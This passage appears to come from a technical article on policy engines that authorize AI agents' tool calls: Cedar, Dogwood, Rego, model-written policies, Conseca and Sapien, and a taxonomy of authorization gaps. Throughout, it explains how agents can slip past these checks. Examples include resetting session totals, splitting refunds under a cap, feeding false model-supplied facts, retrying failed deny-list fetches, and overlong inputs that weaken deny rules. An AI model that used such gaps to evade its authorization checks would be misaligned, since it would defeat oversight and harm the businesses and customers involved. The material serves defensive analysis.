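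Such a total covers only one session. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the caller chooses the session ID and sends it with each request, so a new ID starts a new total. A caller can therefore open a context gap by starting a new session, and AWS warns that these limits don't stop a determined caller. The time window can't exceed 24 hours, so one refund a day for ten days would also be allowed. To limit refunds whatever the caller does, the payment system itself has to keep a total for each employee or customer.

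A rule that caps a running total also needs careful wording. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) repeats AWS's example of three $2,000 transfers that arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished when the engine decides, while a rule that adds up requested transfers denies the third. The rules differ by one word and behave identically when the agent makes its calls one after another, so an ordinary test might not distinguish them.

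The solver also can't check rules that depend on history, because Cedar's analysis tools don't support Dogwood's temporal conditions. InfoQ reports that this is why AWS made a separate language instead of extending Cedar. A company can still rely on some of the solver's proofs if it uses temporal conditions only in forbid rules, which can remove permissions but never add them. If the solver proves that the plain Cedar rules never allow a certain request, that proof remains valid however many temporal forbid rules the company adds. The proof may not hold if the company adds a temporal permit rule. Temporal forbid rules can also invalidate a proof that a request is always allowed.

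### The 90-day refund rule

Even for a single request that passes through an enforcing gateway, a proof can be about the wrong fact. AWS's sample rule against late refunds denies a request if

stated order date + 90 days < current time

The rule denies a refund if the order date supplied by the model is more than 90 days before the current time, which AWS supplies when the engine evaluates the rule. AWS writes that the rule denies any refund issued more than 90 days after the order date, but this is true only if the model supplies the correct date.

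Suppose a customer ordered a lamp on 1 March and asks for a refund on 7 October, 220 days later. The customer tells the agent that the lamp arrived "last month", and the model enters 1 September as the order date. With that date, the rule permits a refund until 30 November, so the engine allows the request. The solver would still prove that no request with an order date more than 90 days old is allowed. The proof would be correct, but it covers only the dates entered in requests, so the retailer still refunds a lamp it sold seven months earlier.

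The model also supplies the refund amount, but a false amount can't produce a $600 refund, because the engine checks the same number that the tool pays out. If the model enters $120 instead of $600, the engine allows the call and the customer gets $120. The tool doesn't need the order date, however, and may find the order by its number and pay the refund without using the date. In that case, a false date can make the engine allow the refund and has no other effect.

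This is an inference from the published example, since AWS doesn't describe what its refund tool does with the date. A tool that compares the date with the order record would enforce the limit. The distinction applies to every fact in AWS's sample rules:

| Fact in the rule | Who supplies it | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Customer tier | Identity service, in the login token | The rule fails, but the model can't cause this |
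| Current time | AWS | The rule fails, but the model can't cause this |
| Refund amount | Model | The customer gets the wrong amount, still below the limit |
| Order date | Model | An old order gets a refund, unless the tool checks the record |
| Order quantity | Model | It depends on whether the tool uses this quantity or the one in the stored order |

AWS writes that Cedar restricts a tool's inputs to permitted values, without distinguishing between those inputs. This restriction blocks forbidden values but not false values that are permitted. The gift card rule above has the same weakness, because the information about how the customer paid comes from the model.

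The simplest remedy is for the refund tool to look up the order and refuse the refund if the order is too old. This moves the rule into the tool's code, which Cedar's analysis can't check. Alternatively, a trusted program in front of the engine could fetch the date from the order record and use it to replace the date the model supplied. The rule would then stay in Cedar and the solver's proof would apply to the real date, but the gateway would depend on the order database for every refund.

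Dogwood offers a third way. One of AWS's examples permits a transfer only to an account number that a lookup tool returned earlier in the session, which stops the model from inventing one. A refund rule could likewise require the order date in the call to be one that an earlier lookup returned. The rule would have to match the order number and the date to the same lookup, or the agent could look up two orders and submit the old one's number with the recent one's date. AWS's transfer rule has a similar limit. If an agent has looked up two customers' accounts in a session, the rule accepts a transfer to either, including the one the user didn't mean.

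## Cedar and other engines: proving that the engine follows its own rules

The solver's proofs also assume that the policy engine evaluates rules the way the formulas describe. A bug in the engine can allow a request that a correct policy denies. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) describes such a bug in OPNsense, an open-source firewall (CVE-2019-11816). The firewall's list of access rules was correct, but the code that applied it looked for the name of a permitted page anywhere in the requested web address instead of comparing the whole address. Users could therefore reach pages that the list withheld from them, including user management. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks have had comparable bugs in their security gateways. One Cisco flaw from 2025 was a bypass of the patch for a flaw that had appeared in the same component seven years earlier.

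### How Amazon built Cedar

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, call their method verification-guided development. It has four steps:

1. Write a short model of Cedar in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.
2. State the properties that the model should have and prove them, with Lean checking every step.
3. Write a separate engine for customers in Rust, a conventional programming language.
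4. Give the same random policies and requests to the model and the engine, and compare the results.

The model covers three parts of Cedar. The evaluator works out whether one policy matches a request, the authorizer combines the matches into a decision, and the validator checks policies for errors before anyone uses them. The model has 1,673 lines. The Rust code has 15,693, but it also includes optimizations, error messages and a parser, which reads policy text and has no model.

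The authorizer follows Cedar's usual rule for combining policies. It allows a request when at least one permit policy matches and no forbid policy matches, and denies it otherwise.

The team proved several theorems that hold for every set of policies and every request:

- **Forbid overrides permit:** if F ≠ ∅, the decision is deny.
- **Default deny:** if P = ∅, the decision is deny.
- **Order independence:** the order in which the authorizer evaluates the policies, and any duplicates among them, make no difference to the decision.
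- **Sound slicing:** Cedar saves time by evaluating only the policies relevant to a request, and this gives the same decision as evaluating all of them.
- **Validation soundness:** if the validator accepts a policy, evaluating it never causes a type error, such as adding a number to a date, as long as the request and the data have the declared structure.

The first two follow almost directly from the combining rule. Sound slicing is less obvious and matters for security, because a slice that omitted a relevant forbid policy could let a forbidden request through. The validator accounts for 4,686 of the 5,714 lines of proof.

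Amazon has two versions because neither running the Lean model itself nor proving the Rust code correct directly was practical. Lean can translate its programs into C, but few programmers know Lean, it lacks many common libraries, and engineers would have had to trace failures through machine-written C. The tools available for proving Rust code correct could not handle much of Rust's standard library.

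### What proof and testing each found

| Method | What the team checked | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The validator's model | 4 |
| Differential testing | Whether Rust and Lean reach the same authorization results | 6 |
| Differential testing | Whether Rust and Lean accept the same policies as valid | 4 |
| Property-based testing | Whether a policy survives being printed and read back | 8 |
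| Property-based testing | Whether validated policies run without type errors | 3 |

Differential testing compares two programs that should behave identically. Property-based testing runs one program on random inputs and checks that a stated property holds. The Cedar team tested the parser this way. The team found 21 bugs through the two kinds of testing and four through proof. One of those four made the validator run forever on certain inputs.

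Tests with a single policy and a complex condition found all six authorization bugs, while tests that combined several simple policies found none. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in evaluating conditions rather than in the rule for combining policies, which the first theorems describe.

In one disagreement, the Rust engine accepted internet addresses containing octal (base 8) numbers and the model did not. Programs can read 010.0.0.1 as either 10.0.0.1 (decimal) or 8.0.0.1 (octal), so a rule that admits only a company's own network could check a different address from the one the rest of the system uses. A disagreement does not show which version is wrong, and in another case, over IPv6 addresses, the mistake was in the model. According to SoS-VO's *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language*, the team sometimes used the Rust code to check the model before attempting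 a proof.

Completely random policies would mostly refer to users and attributes that don't exist, and would test little besides error handling. The team's generator therefore creates a schema (a description of the types of users, resources and actions), then data that fits the schema, and then policies and requests that use the data. Even then, 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false". Another generator reduced that share to 9.7%. The tests run for six hours a day on each target, which means millions of inputs for most of them.

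### The gap between the model and the engine

The theorems apply to the Lean model. Only the tests connect them to the Rust engine that customers run. If a fraction q of random inputs triggers a bug, N independent tests all miss it with probability

(1 − q)^N ≈ e^(−qN)

Ten million tests will almost certainly find a bug that one input in a million triggers, but they have about a 90% chance of missing a bug that one input in a hundred million triggers. These figures are rough, because the test program favours inputs that reach code it has not yet run, and testing every day raises the chance of finding a bug. However, testing cannot find a bug if the generator cannot produce an input that triggers it, and an attacker can choose inputs deliberately rather than at random.

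Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that their tests missed, including the endless validator run that the proof exposed. Three needed inputs that the test generators produced too rarely or never, three involved malformed policies or schemas, and three were in functions that the tests did not call. The most worrying bug for access control was in the Rust version of "in", the operator that checks whether a user belongs to a group or a file to a folder. A wrong result could give an outsider a group's permissions or stop a forbid policy from matching. The developers have fixed all nine bugs.

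The solver's analysis also depends on the compiler that turns policies into formulas. As of 2024, Cutler and colleagues had proved the compiler's method correct on paper and were still working on a proof that Lean could check.

Amazon took a different approach with another authorization engine, originally written in Java. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* (2025) describes how Amazon's engineers wrote a new engine in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and compiled it into readable Java, so the running code comes from the verified program. They still compared the new engine with 10¹⁵ samples from live use before deploying it, because a proof cannot establish that the specification matches the old system's behavior.

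### Generating the code that enforces the policy

Iammongkol and his co-authors use a proof where Cedar's developers use tests. Their tool, EverParse, takes a description of a data format and generates C code that accepts only data in that format, along with a machine-checked proof that it does. They describe a format that a request matches only if the policy allows it. The generated code then makes the access decision, so there is no separate interpreter that could apply the policy incorrectly.

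The gate, as they call their enforcement point, puts the policy, the request and the facts about the session into a block of 75 bytes, with each item at a fixed position. Each rule names a path (the part of the web address that identifies a resource), the permitted methods (such as reading or changing it), a minimum role and a set of required scopes. Rule i matches if

path = pathᵢ ∧ method ∈ methodsᵢ ∧ role ≥ roleᵢ ∧ scopesᵢ ⊆ scopes

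and the gate accepts the request if

(request count < 50) ∧ (rule 1 matches ∨ … ∨ rule 8 matches)

Suppose one rule lets administrators read and change a settings page, and another lets operators read it. If an operator tries to change the page, the request doesn't match the first rule's role or the second rule's method, so the gate denies it. Unused rule slots hold a reserved path number that no request can have, so a gate with eight empty slots denies every request without a programmed default.

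Two proofs guarantee that, for every policy, request and session in this language, the gate accepts the request if and only if the formula is true. First, EverParse's toolchain, which includes an SMT solver, proves that the C code accepts exactly the blocks of bytes that meet the format's conditions. The researchers then prove on paper that these conditions are equivalent to the formula above. Because the proofs cover all byte values, an administrator can change the rules for existing paths without a new proof.

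The language is much narrower than Cedar. It has three ranked roles and exact paths without wildcards. It has no forbid rules, and a rule has no field for an amount or a time of day, so it could not express AWS's $500 refund limit or the contractor's office hours. Adding a path means running the toolchain again. The solver needed about 22 GB of memory for 24 rules and ran out of memory at 32 rules. By splitting the rules into groups of eight, the researchers verified enough slots for all 420 paths in OPNsense's access list in about 17 minutes, but the version they deployed has only eight rules.

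| Link in the chain | Cedar | Verified parse constraints |
|---|---|---|
| The running code follows the decision rule | Random tests | Machine-checked proof and a short paper proof |
| The program reads its input correctly | Random tests | Machine-checked proof for web requests, then unverified copying into the block |
| The facts about the user are true | Trusted | Trusted |
| The compilers and proof tools work | Trusted | Trusted |

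The copying step is a short piece of handwritten C that the researchers checked by inspection and 46 tests. If it put a value in the wrong position, the verified code would apply its rules correctly but to the wrong data. The gate runs on seL4, an operating system kernel that has its own correctness proof and keeps other programs from altering the gate's data. However, the researchers did not use seL4's fully verified configuration. The component that logs users in and assigns their roles is also unverified. If it logged in an impostor as an administrator, as happened at ServiceNow, the impostor would get past the gate.

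### How errors and missing facts turn a denial into a permission

An engine's rules also determine what happens when a policy produces an error. Cedar skips the policy, even if it is a forbid policy. The most common cause of these errors is a missing attribute.

Suppose a company permits contractors to read everything in a shared folder and adds a forbid policy for files with the label "restricted". An employee then uploads a restricted file and forgets the label. The result depends on how the author wrote the forbid policy:

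| Forbid policy | What happens with the unlabelled file | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid if the label is "restricted" | Error, so Cedar skips the policy | Allow |
| Forbid if there is a label and it is "restricted" | The policy doesn't match | Allow |
| Forbid unless there is a label and it is "public" | The policy matches | Deny |

If the schema marks the label as optional, the validator rejects the first version. Cedar's security documentation recommends checking that an optional attribute exists before using it, which leads to the second version. That version passes validation and never causes an error, but contractors can still read the file. Validation doesn't determine what a missing label should mean, so the policy author has to decide that and write a policy like the third.

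The validator also does not rule out every error. Cutler and colleagues' theorem assumes that the data fit the schema and that every user and resource named in the policy and request exists. Even then, it allows for arithmetic overflow, which occurs when a result is too large for Cedar's 64-bit numbers. A validated forbid policy that adds two amounts from a tool call could fail if the amounts are very large. The application can refuse any request for which Cedar reports an error, but then one faulty policy could lock everyone out.

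Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent engine, has a different problem with missing facts. An expression that refers to a missing value is undefined, which is neither true nor false, and putting "not" in front of it gives true. A policy that allows a user who is not suspended will therefore allow a user whose record has no suspension field. A safer policy would require the record to state that the user is active, because it would deny access if that field were missing.

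Non-determinism means that the same request can get different answers at different times. Rego policies can call functions that contact other systems over a network. Suppose a policy denies users on a list that it fetches from another server, and treats a failed fetch as an empty list. If one fetch in a hundred fails at random, a banned user's request gets through with probability

1 − 0.99ⁿ

after n attempts, or about 63% after a hundred. A person might give up before then, but an agent can keep retrying, and a retry is a move that changes the context without anyone's help. Cedar policies cannot contact other systems. The application has to supply every fact with the request, so the same policies, data and request always produce the same decision. The application could still mishandle a failed fetch of its own, though, before it calls Cedar.

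### Two comparisons of policy engines

In 2024, Amazon Web Services hired Trail of Bits to compare Cedar, Rego and OpenFGA, which grants access based on relationships such as document ownership. Amazon created Cedar, so it had an interest in the result. Trail of Bits defined a generic system that uses a policy language, listed the threats to it, and assessed how well each language mitigates them, according to the forum post *Comparative Assessment via Threat Model*. Its assignment also included recommending improvements to the design of policy languages in general. Because the comparison was a threat model, it assessed the designs but did not measure how the engines behave.

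Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines* builds on that work with tests that run the engines. Teleport, which makes software that controls access to computer systems, paid the security company Doyensec to develop the benchmark and included its own engine, so it too had an interest in the results. The 27 tests cover wrong decisions after errors or undefined values, inputs that overload the engine, functions that reach the network or host machine, unusual encodings, and insiders who tamper with the engine's components.

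For each test, Doyensec prepared equivalent policies and requests for every engine to which the test applied, and specified the expected result. The benchmark runs each engine in its own container and compares the actual result with the expected one. Some entries in the published results are predictions, which the table counts separately:

| Engine | Passed | Failed | Predicted to pass | Predicted to fail | Not applicable |
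|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rego | 5 | 13 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Cedar | 11 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| OpenFGA | 10 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Teleport | 12 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

Of the 90 applicable results, 32 are predictions. For example, Doyensec predicts that Cedar will fail to enforce deny rules when errors occur, which agrees with Cedar's documented behaviour. Rego failed this test, while OpenFGA and Teleport's engine passed. Rego was also the only engine to fail the tests of undefined values. It failed the test for built-in functions with unpredictable results too, which Doyensec expects the other three engines to pass. Cedar actually failed only one test, which checked whether validation catches arithmetic overflow and missing users or resources.

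The totals are a poor basis for choosing an engine. Rego has more features than the others, so more of the tests apply to it. Doyensec predicts that every engine but Rego will fail a test because it can't print values during evaluation, which is a matter of convenience as much as security. The timing tests look unreliable, since Rego failed with 1,000 sets of data but passed with 10,000 and 100,000. Doyensec also predicts that all four engines will fail a test about memory-unsafe operations, although Cedar's developers say their engine uses only the safe part of Rust.

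The benchmark is meant to track one engine from version to version. Teleport advises against using it to rank engines, partly because nobody tuned them for it. A company could run it before each upgrade and add a test that evaluates its own forbid policies against a request with a missing attribute.

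## Policies written by language models

Even a correct policy engine applies whatever policy it receives, and companies increasingly have language models write those policies. Few people in a company know a policy language such as Cedar, but many can describe in English who should be allowed to do what. Agents also increase the number of rules needed. Toolathlon, a benchmark of long computer tasks, gives agents more than 600 tools, and each may need different rules for different users, times and tasks.

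The danger is that a language model writes a rule that compiles and looks reasonable but grants access nobody approved. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome et al., 2026) contrasts this with a memory bug, which often reveals itself by crashing the program. A rule that lets one user read another's record causes no crash, and it is a mistake only if somebody meant to forbid that access.

### AutoCedar: agreeing on the target first

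AutoCedar, built by Vatsa and colleagues, starts from a requirements document in ordinary language and the application's Cedar schema, if there is one. In their running example, a musician shares an album through a web app. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. Fans may stream released tracks, and everything else is denied.

A model translates the document in small pieces. One piece might declare that every track belongs to an album, and another might state the condition that a track is not under embargo. A reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves or rejects each piece. AutoCedar then combines the approved pieces into floors, which are requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow. If L is the set of requests in the floors, U the set that the ceilings allow, and P the set that the finished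 policy allows, the policy passes when

L ⊆ P ⊆ U

The model writes the policy only after this, and Cedar's solver then checks it against these limits. The album needs seven checks: three floors, two ceilings and two tests for runtime errors.

The model's first policy for the album passed all seven, so the researchers deleted its embargo rule by hand to demonstrate a correction:

1. The solver found a request that the damaged policy allowed and the ceiling did not, in which the producer downloads a track under embargo.
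2. AutoCedar put this counterexample into a message to the model, together with the ceiling, the policy's download rules and an instruction to tighten the conditions.
3. The model has to revise the policy while the floors and ceilings stay fixed, so it can't pass by changing the standard.

If a policy denies access that a floor requires it to allow, AutoCedar tells the model to loosen the policy. For example, in a run on the requirements of CyberChair, a conference management system, the first draft stopped reviewers from reading their own submitted reviews. The second draft passed all 79 checks. By default, AutoCedar returns no policy after 20 failed attempts.

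### What AutoCedar's results measure

The researchers' benchmark, CedarBench, supplies the schema and target for each of its 221 tasks, so it tests only the drafting and correcting of policies. GPT-5.5 satisfied every target in an average of 1.67 attempts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in an average of 2.51. On a subset of 100 tasks, GPT-5.5 satisfied 84 targets when it saw the target but had only one attempt. It satisfied 94 when it could retry using the solver's own output, and all 100 when it could retry using AutoCedar's messages.

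Two other tests check whether the policies match what the requirements meant. One has 200 requirements, each with a correct policy that the model doesn't see. The other has 316 access requests based on three real requirements documents. The baseline is the same model, GPT-6-Luna, writing the policy directly.

| Result | AutoCedar | Direct generation |
|---|---|---|
| Policies completed, of 200 | 197 | 200 |
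| Policies equivalent to the correct one | 178 | 132 |
| Requests the generated schema could express, of 316 | 270 | 253 |
| Requests decided correctly | 268 | 109 |

AutoCedar does much better, but 19 of its 197 completed policies were wrong despite passing every check. In 17 of these, a floor included requests that the correct policy denies, so the solver had proved that the policy granted access it should have withheld.

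The solver can't find these mistakes because they were in the target. In the album example, a model might treat "band member" as a role that a user either has or lacks, which would let members of any band download the tracks. Every later check uses the schema's vocabulary, so only the reviewer could catch this error. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet tested how well human reviewers catch such mistakes. The 200 requirements were easier than real ones because a model wrote them from exact specifications.

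### Rules for a medical agent

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) use a similar loop in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, but without an approved target. A model drafts Cedar rules from the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the organization's written policy. A "hard critic" then checks the syntax and, like AgentCore's authoring loop, looks for general faults such as rules that can never apply. Only the "soft critic", a set of further model calls, judges whether the rules match the text, so a rule with the wrong meaning can get through if those calls miss the error.

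Mondl and colleagues tested the program on MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents work with electronic medical records. Hong and colleagues had earlier written an 88-rule safety policy for the benchmark and programmed checks for 23 of the rules by hand. Some of the other rules, such as those about tone, are hard to express as a check on a tool call. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through their generated rules and some rules that a model had copied from Hong and colleagues' server code.

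The rules blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record, and all 99 such runs in the hostile tasks. Mondl and colleagues present this as broad coverage of the written policy. But a single rule against all changes would have blocked every one of these runs, and they did not measure whether the agent could still do its work. The two rules that fired most often require the user's confirmation before a change. Because the test replayed earlier runs, the agent could not ask for confirmation and try again, as a live agent could have.

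Comments in the published rules record several corrections. The written policy allows the use of patient data only for patient care. An earlier draft listed forbidden purposes, so it allowed requests with unlisted purposes, such as "quality improvement". The corrected rule forbids every stated purpose except "patient care". Another draft listed query sizes that were too large but missed others, such as 75 and 1,000. Its replacement forbids any query for more than 50 results, although the written policy requires only that queries retrieve no more than is needed and gives no number. The faulty drafts were valid rules that applied to some requests, so the hard critic's checks gave no reason to reject them. The paper doesn't identify who or what found the mistakes.

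Rules can also combine badly. One rule forbids marking an order as urgent unless the user asked for urgency. Another, copied from the server code, forbids every stated priority except the most urgent. Together they block any order that states a priority unless the user asked for urgency. A search for contradictions would miss this problem, because some urgent orders still pass.

### Facts about earlier actions

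Many of the medical rules depend on what has already happened in a session, which a Cedar rule can't access. Mondl and colleagues call Cedar "stateless by design" and put a separate program in front of it that reads the session so far and adds facts to the context, such as which patient the session concerns and whether the user has confirmed a change.

Cedar's analysis doesn't cover that program, which records an allergy check as confirmed when a user's message matches a pattern of words such as "allergy", "checked" or "none". A message complaining that nobody had checked for allergies might also match.

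The rules also behave differently when the session facts are missing. The set begins with a rule that permits everything, which cancels Cedar's default deny, so an action is allowed unless another rule forbids it. The confirmation rule denies a change if the facts are missing. The rule that limits a session to one patient applies only if they are present, so without them it would not stop the agent from reading a second patient's record. The researchers say that their system blocks actions when an error occurs, but this rule causes no error, like the forbid policy that let contractors read an unlabelled file.

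### Conseca: a new policy for every task

A fixed policy works poorly for a general-purpose assistant because whether an action is appropriate depends on the task. Forwarding an email, for example, is appropriate if the user asked for it but suspicious if the user asked for a summary. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes Conseca, in which a model writes a new policy for each task before the agent begins, and an ordinary program then checks every action against it.

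The policy generator receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and context that the developer has chosen to trust. It must not receive text that an outsider could have written. If an email could influence the generator, the sender could make it write a policy that permits an action it was supposed to block, and the checking program would enforce that policy. The agent still reads the email, but nothing it reads can change the policy.

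Isolation depends on which data the developer treats as trusted. The prototype treats file and directory names as trusted, but some may come from outsiders, for example when a user saves an attachment. Isolation also prevents the generator from determining which actions to permit for some requests, such as "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email".

In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. Conseca's policy lets the agent send email from Alice's account with "urgent" in the subject line and forbids it to delete email. The policy's explanation limits recipients to people on the work email list, but the rule accepts any address that contains "@work.com". Conseca relies on experts, or possibly an automated check, to find such differences.

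Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype on 20 tasks with files and email:

| Policy | Average tasks completed, of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, forbids only deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, forbids all changes | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The results in the last column come from a test with one planted email, which asked the agent to forward messages about security problems. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had told the agent to do what urgent emails requested. The result is promising, but the test was very small.

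### Later evaluations of policies written for one task

Conseca checks each action separately. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that an agent under an attacker's influence could therefore combine permitted actions to cause harm. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge this limit themselves, giving the example of individually harmless emails that become harmful when sent in a flood.

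Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a group that includes both of Conseca's designers, ran the largest later test in *Sapien*. They assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They compared their system, Sapien, with a simplified version of Conseca's approach, in which a model lists the permitted tools for each task.

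| Benchmark | Attacks | Blocked by the tool list | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 949 | 82.7% to 86.8% | 93.2% to 95.2% |
| Toolathlon | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The tool list did badly on Toolathlon because the attacks there misuse tools that the task needs. Conseca would probably do better, since it also restricts the arguments of a call, but it fixes those restrictions before the agent has read anything. If a user asks for a refund to whoever sent money last week, the recipient and amount aren't yet available when Conseca writes the policy. Sapien can require both to match a transaction that the agent has just looked up, but writing its policy takes an average of 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, depending on the model.

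Sapien's generator also made mistakes. Some policies named the folder the agent could write to but not the specific file, so an attacker could change other files there. Others were too strict and blocked legitimate work, for instance by requiring "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury".

*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) criticises Conseca more harshly, saying that its model remains exposed to planted instructions. This seems mistaken, because the generator doesn't read untrusted text and an ordinary program enforces the policy. In the paper's own experiments, attackers who adapted to the defence got past policies chosen by a model in about 10% of the banking scenarios and none in the other three groups of scenarios. There is little other evidence of this kind. *guardscope* (2026) counts one published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor, in which a different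 system, Progent, withstood the single attack template that the testers used.

### A verified policy and an intended one

When developers call a generated policy safe because a solver has verified it, they are relying on the properties the solver was given, and the requirements may not settle what those should be. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, reduced violations 26-fold in an airline test and 4.5-fold in a retail test when the policy text was read as requiring a separate confirmation for each action. The reductions were 14-fold and 2.6-fold when the same text was read as allowing one confirmation for a batch of actions.

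Past decisions can also leave the intended rule uncertain. In *Generation, Not Selection* (2026), a model inferred access rules from a log. In one run it recovered eight of nine intended rules exactly but missed the other, because a broader rule fitted the same 54 permitted requests. The broader rule then allowed a request that the intended one denied.

A rule about office hours can go wrong in this way even when every check passes. Suppose a company's requirements say that during office hours contractors may export files, and that during office hours an export of more than 100 files needs a supervisor's approval. Let h mean that it is office hours, n the number of files, and s that a supervisor has approved. If nobody states that these are the only permitted exports, AutoCedar's method gives

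L = h ∧ (n ≤ 100 ∨ s)

U = ¬h ∨ n ≤ 100 ∨ s

A model drafts a policy that lets contractors export files but forbids unapproved exports of more than 100 files during office hours. It could instead draft a policy that permits exports only during office hours, with the same 100-file limit on unapproved exports.

| Request | Required result | Broad draft | Office-hours draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 p.m., 50 files, no approval | Allow | Allow | Allow |
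| 3 p.m., 5,000 files, no approval | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| 3 p.m., 5,000 files, approved | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 2 a.m., 5,000 files, no approval | None stated | Allow | Deny |

Both drafts satisfy L ⊆ P ⊆ U, so the solver accepts either. Under the broad draft, a contractor who is refused 5,000 files in the afternoon can get them by waiting until night, when no supervisor is likely to be at work. Cedar's default deny doesn't prevent this, because the draft's permit covers the whole day.

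When a document doesn't state whether its list of permitted cases is complete, AutoCedar asks the reviewer. If the reviewer answers yes, U becomes equal to L, and the broad draft fails with a night export as the counterexample. A program could make the question more concrete by having the solver find a request in U but not in L, then asking the reviewer about that request. A manager may not know whether a list is complete but can easily say whether a contractor should be able to export 5,000 files at 2 a.m.

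Even that question covers only facts in the schema. If the schema has no field for the channel, a request from the staff application and one from a chat window are identical to the solver, so it can't produce a counterexample that distinguishes them, whatever the reviewer has said about the list.

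## The classes of gap and how to audit for them

A solver can't distinguish a chat window from a staff application if the schema has no field for the channel, so a person has to decide which facts, paths and moves to examine. The cases so far fall into eight classes, which suggest where to look.

### Eight ways in which a gap arises

| Class | What goes wrong | Case | Invariant it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
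| Weak identity | A channel accepts poor proof of who is calling | ServiceNow's chat channel, which linked accounts by email address | Every channel to an effect requires the proof of identity that the effect calls for |
| Unbound identity | The system checks a login but doesn't tie it to the caller of each request | MCP servers that ran Ben's call on Ana's login | A call uses only authority that its own caller obtained |
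| Lost requester | A program acts for somebody, and its request doesn't show for whom | The contractor's overnight job | Nobody gets through a delegate what the owner withholds from them |
| Missing check | Several paths lead to one effect, and at least one omits the check | OpenClaw's device pairing | Every path to an effect applies the same rule |
| Linked resources | Data flows to a place with a wider audience, or a resource has a second name that the rule doesn't cover | Private GitHub data in a public pull request; a symbolic link that got past a deny rule | Data reaches only people who may read its source, and a resource's name doesn't affect the decision |
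| Stale decision | Something changes between the check and the use | A script that a colleague edited after its approval | A permission still holds when the program uses it |
| Permitted sequence | Each call is within the rule, but together they exceed what the owner allows | Ten refunds of $499 under a $500 limit | A limit applies to the combined effect of all calls |
| Weakening check | Evaluation fails or costs too much, and the program returns a laxer answer | A coding agent's deny rules on long inputs | An incomplete evaluation never permits more than a complete one |

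A single case can break several of these invariants. ServiceNow's chat channel accepted weak proof of identity and also reached an internal topic without the login that the official interface required. Fixing one fault would have left the other in place, so an auditor should check a system against all eight invariants even after finding a gap.

The refund with a false order date fits none of the classes exactly. It is closest to weak identity, because in both cases the engine relies on an unverified claim. An auditor can cover this case by applying the weak identity invariant to every fact in the request as well as to the caller's name.

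Remedies for permitted sequences are the least developed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, identifies two main gaps in existing mechanisms: limits on the combined effect of calls, and enforcement while the agent is running.

### Checks that weaken when they can't finish

Access systems often have a third answer besides allow and deny, which is to ask the user. The three can be ordered by strictness:

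allow < ask < deny

Let full(x) be the answer that a complete evaluation of request x would give, and let actual(x) be the answer that the program returns. The invariant is

actual(x) ≥ full(x) for every request x

If the evaluation stops early, the program doesn't have full(x), so deny is the only answer certain to satisfy the invariant. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026) reported that one coding agent's deny rules fell back to a user prompt on very long inputs. VPN Central's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* reported that the developer has since fixed this.

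Asking the user is stricter than allowing a request but weaker than refusing it, because the user may not know that a rule forbids the action. Salmon (2026), in *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows*, notes that many production systems approve such prompts automatically or run with no user present, so the prompt may provide no protection.

Refusing whatever the engine can't evaluate also has drawbacks, which is why Cedar skips faulty policies instead. When an input is merely too long, the program can reduce these drawbacks by refusing it and telling the agent to submit it in shorter parts, each of which the engine can check in full.

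### How other lists divide the same problems

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, start from a theorem instead of a collection of cases. They say that an action escalates privilege if anybody who influenced it lacks permission for it at that moment. If I is the set of people and agents who influenced action a, and P(u, a) means that u may perform a, the action may proceed only if

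P(u, a) holds for every u in I

They prove that their enforcement program never admits an escalating action under five conditions, most of which correspond to classes in the table:

| Condition in the theorem | Class of gap if it fails |
|---|---|
| Every action passes through the check | Missing check |
| The record of who influenced the data survives each step | Lost requester, linked resources |
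| The set of influencing people is known and not empty | Weakening check |
| The program checks permissions afresh for each action | Stale decision |
| The action that runs is the one that the program checked | Stale decision |

The theorem has no condition for permitted sequences because it applies to one action at a time. It also takes each person's identity as given, so it wouldn't have stopped ServiceNow's impostor. The proof depends on an accurate record of influence, which is hard to keep when a model mixes text from many sources. In the researchers' tests so far, agents have only read data, so there is no evidence from these tests about how the rule works when an agent changes something.

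Two other lists from 2026 are specific to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, name 38 threats. They went through each part of the protocol and considered what an attacker could "control, inject, forge, or exhaust" there. They then compared the results with existing threat lists, dropped any candidate without a documented attack or demonstration, and grouped the rest by the kind of defence each one needs. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, give a shorter list of six ways in which authorization fails in MCP. The closest matches are:

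| Class | MCP-38 | AI Identity |
|---|---|---|
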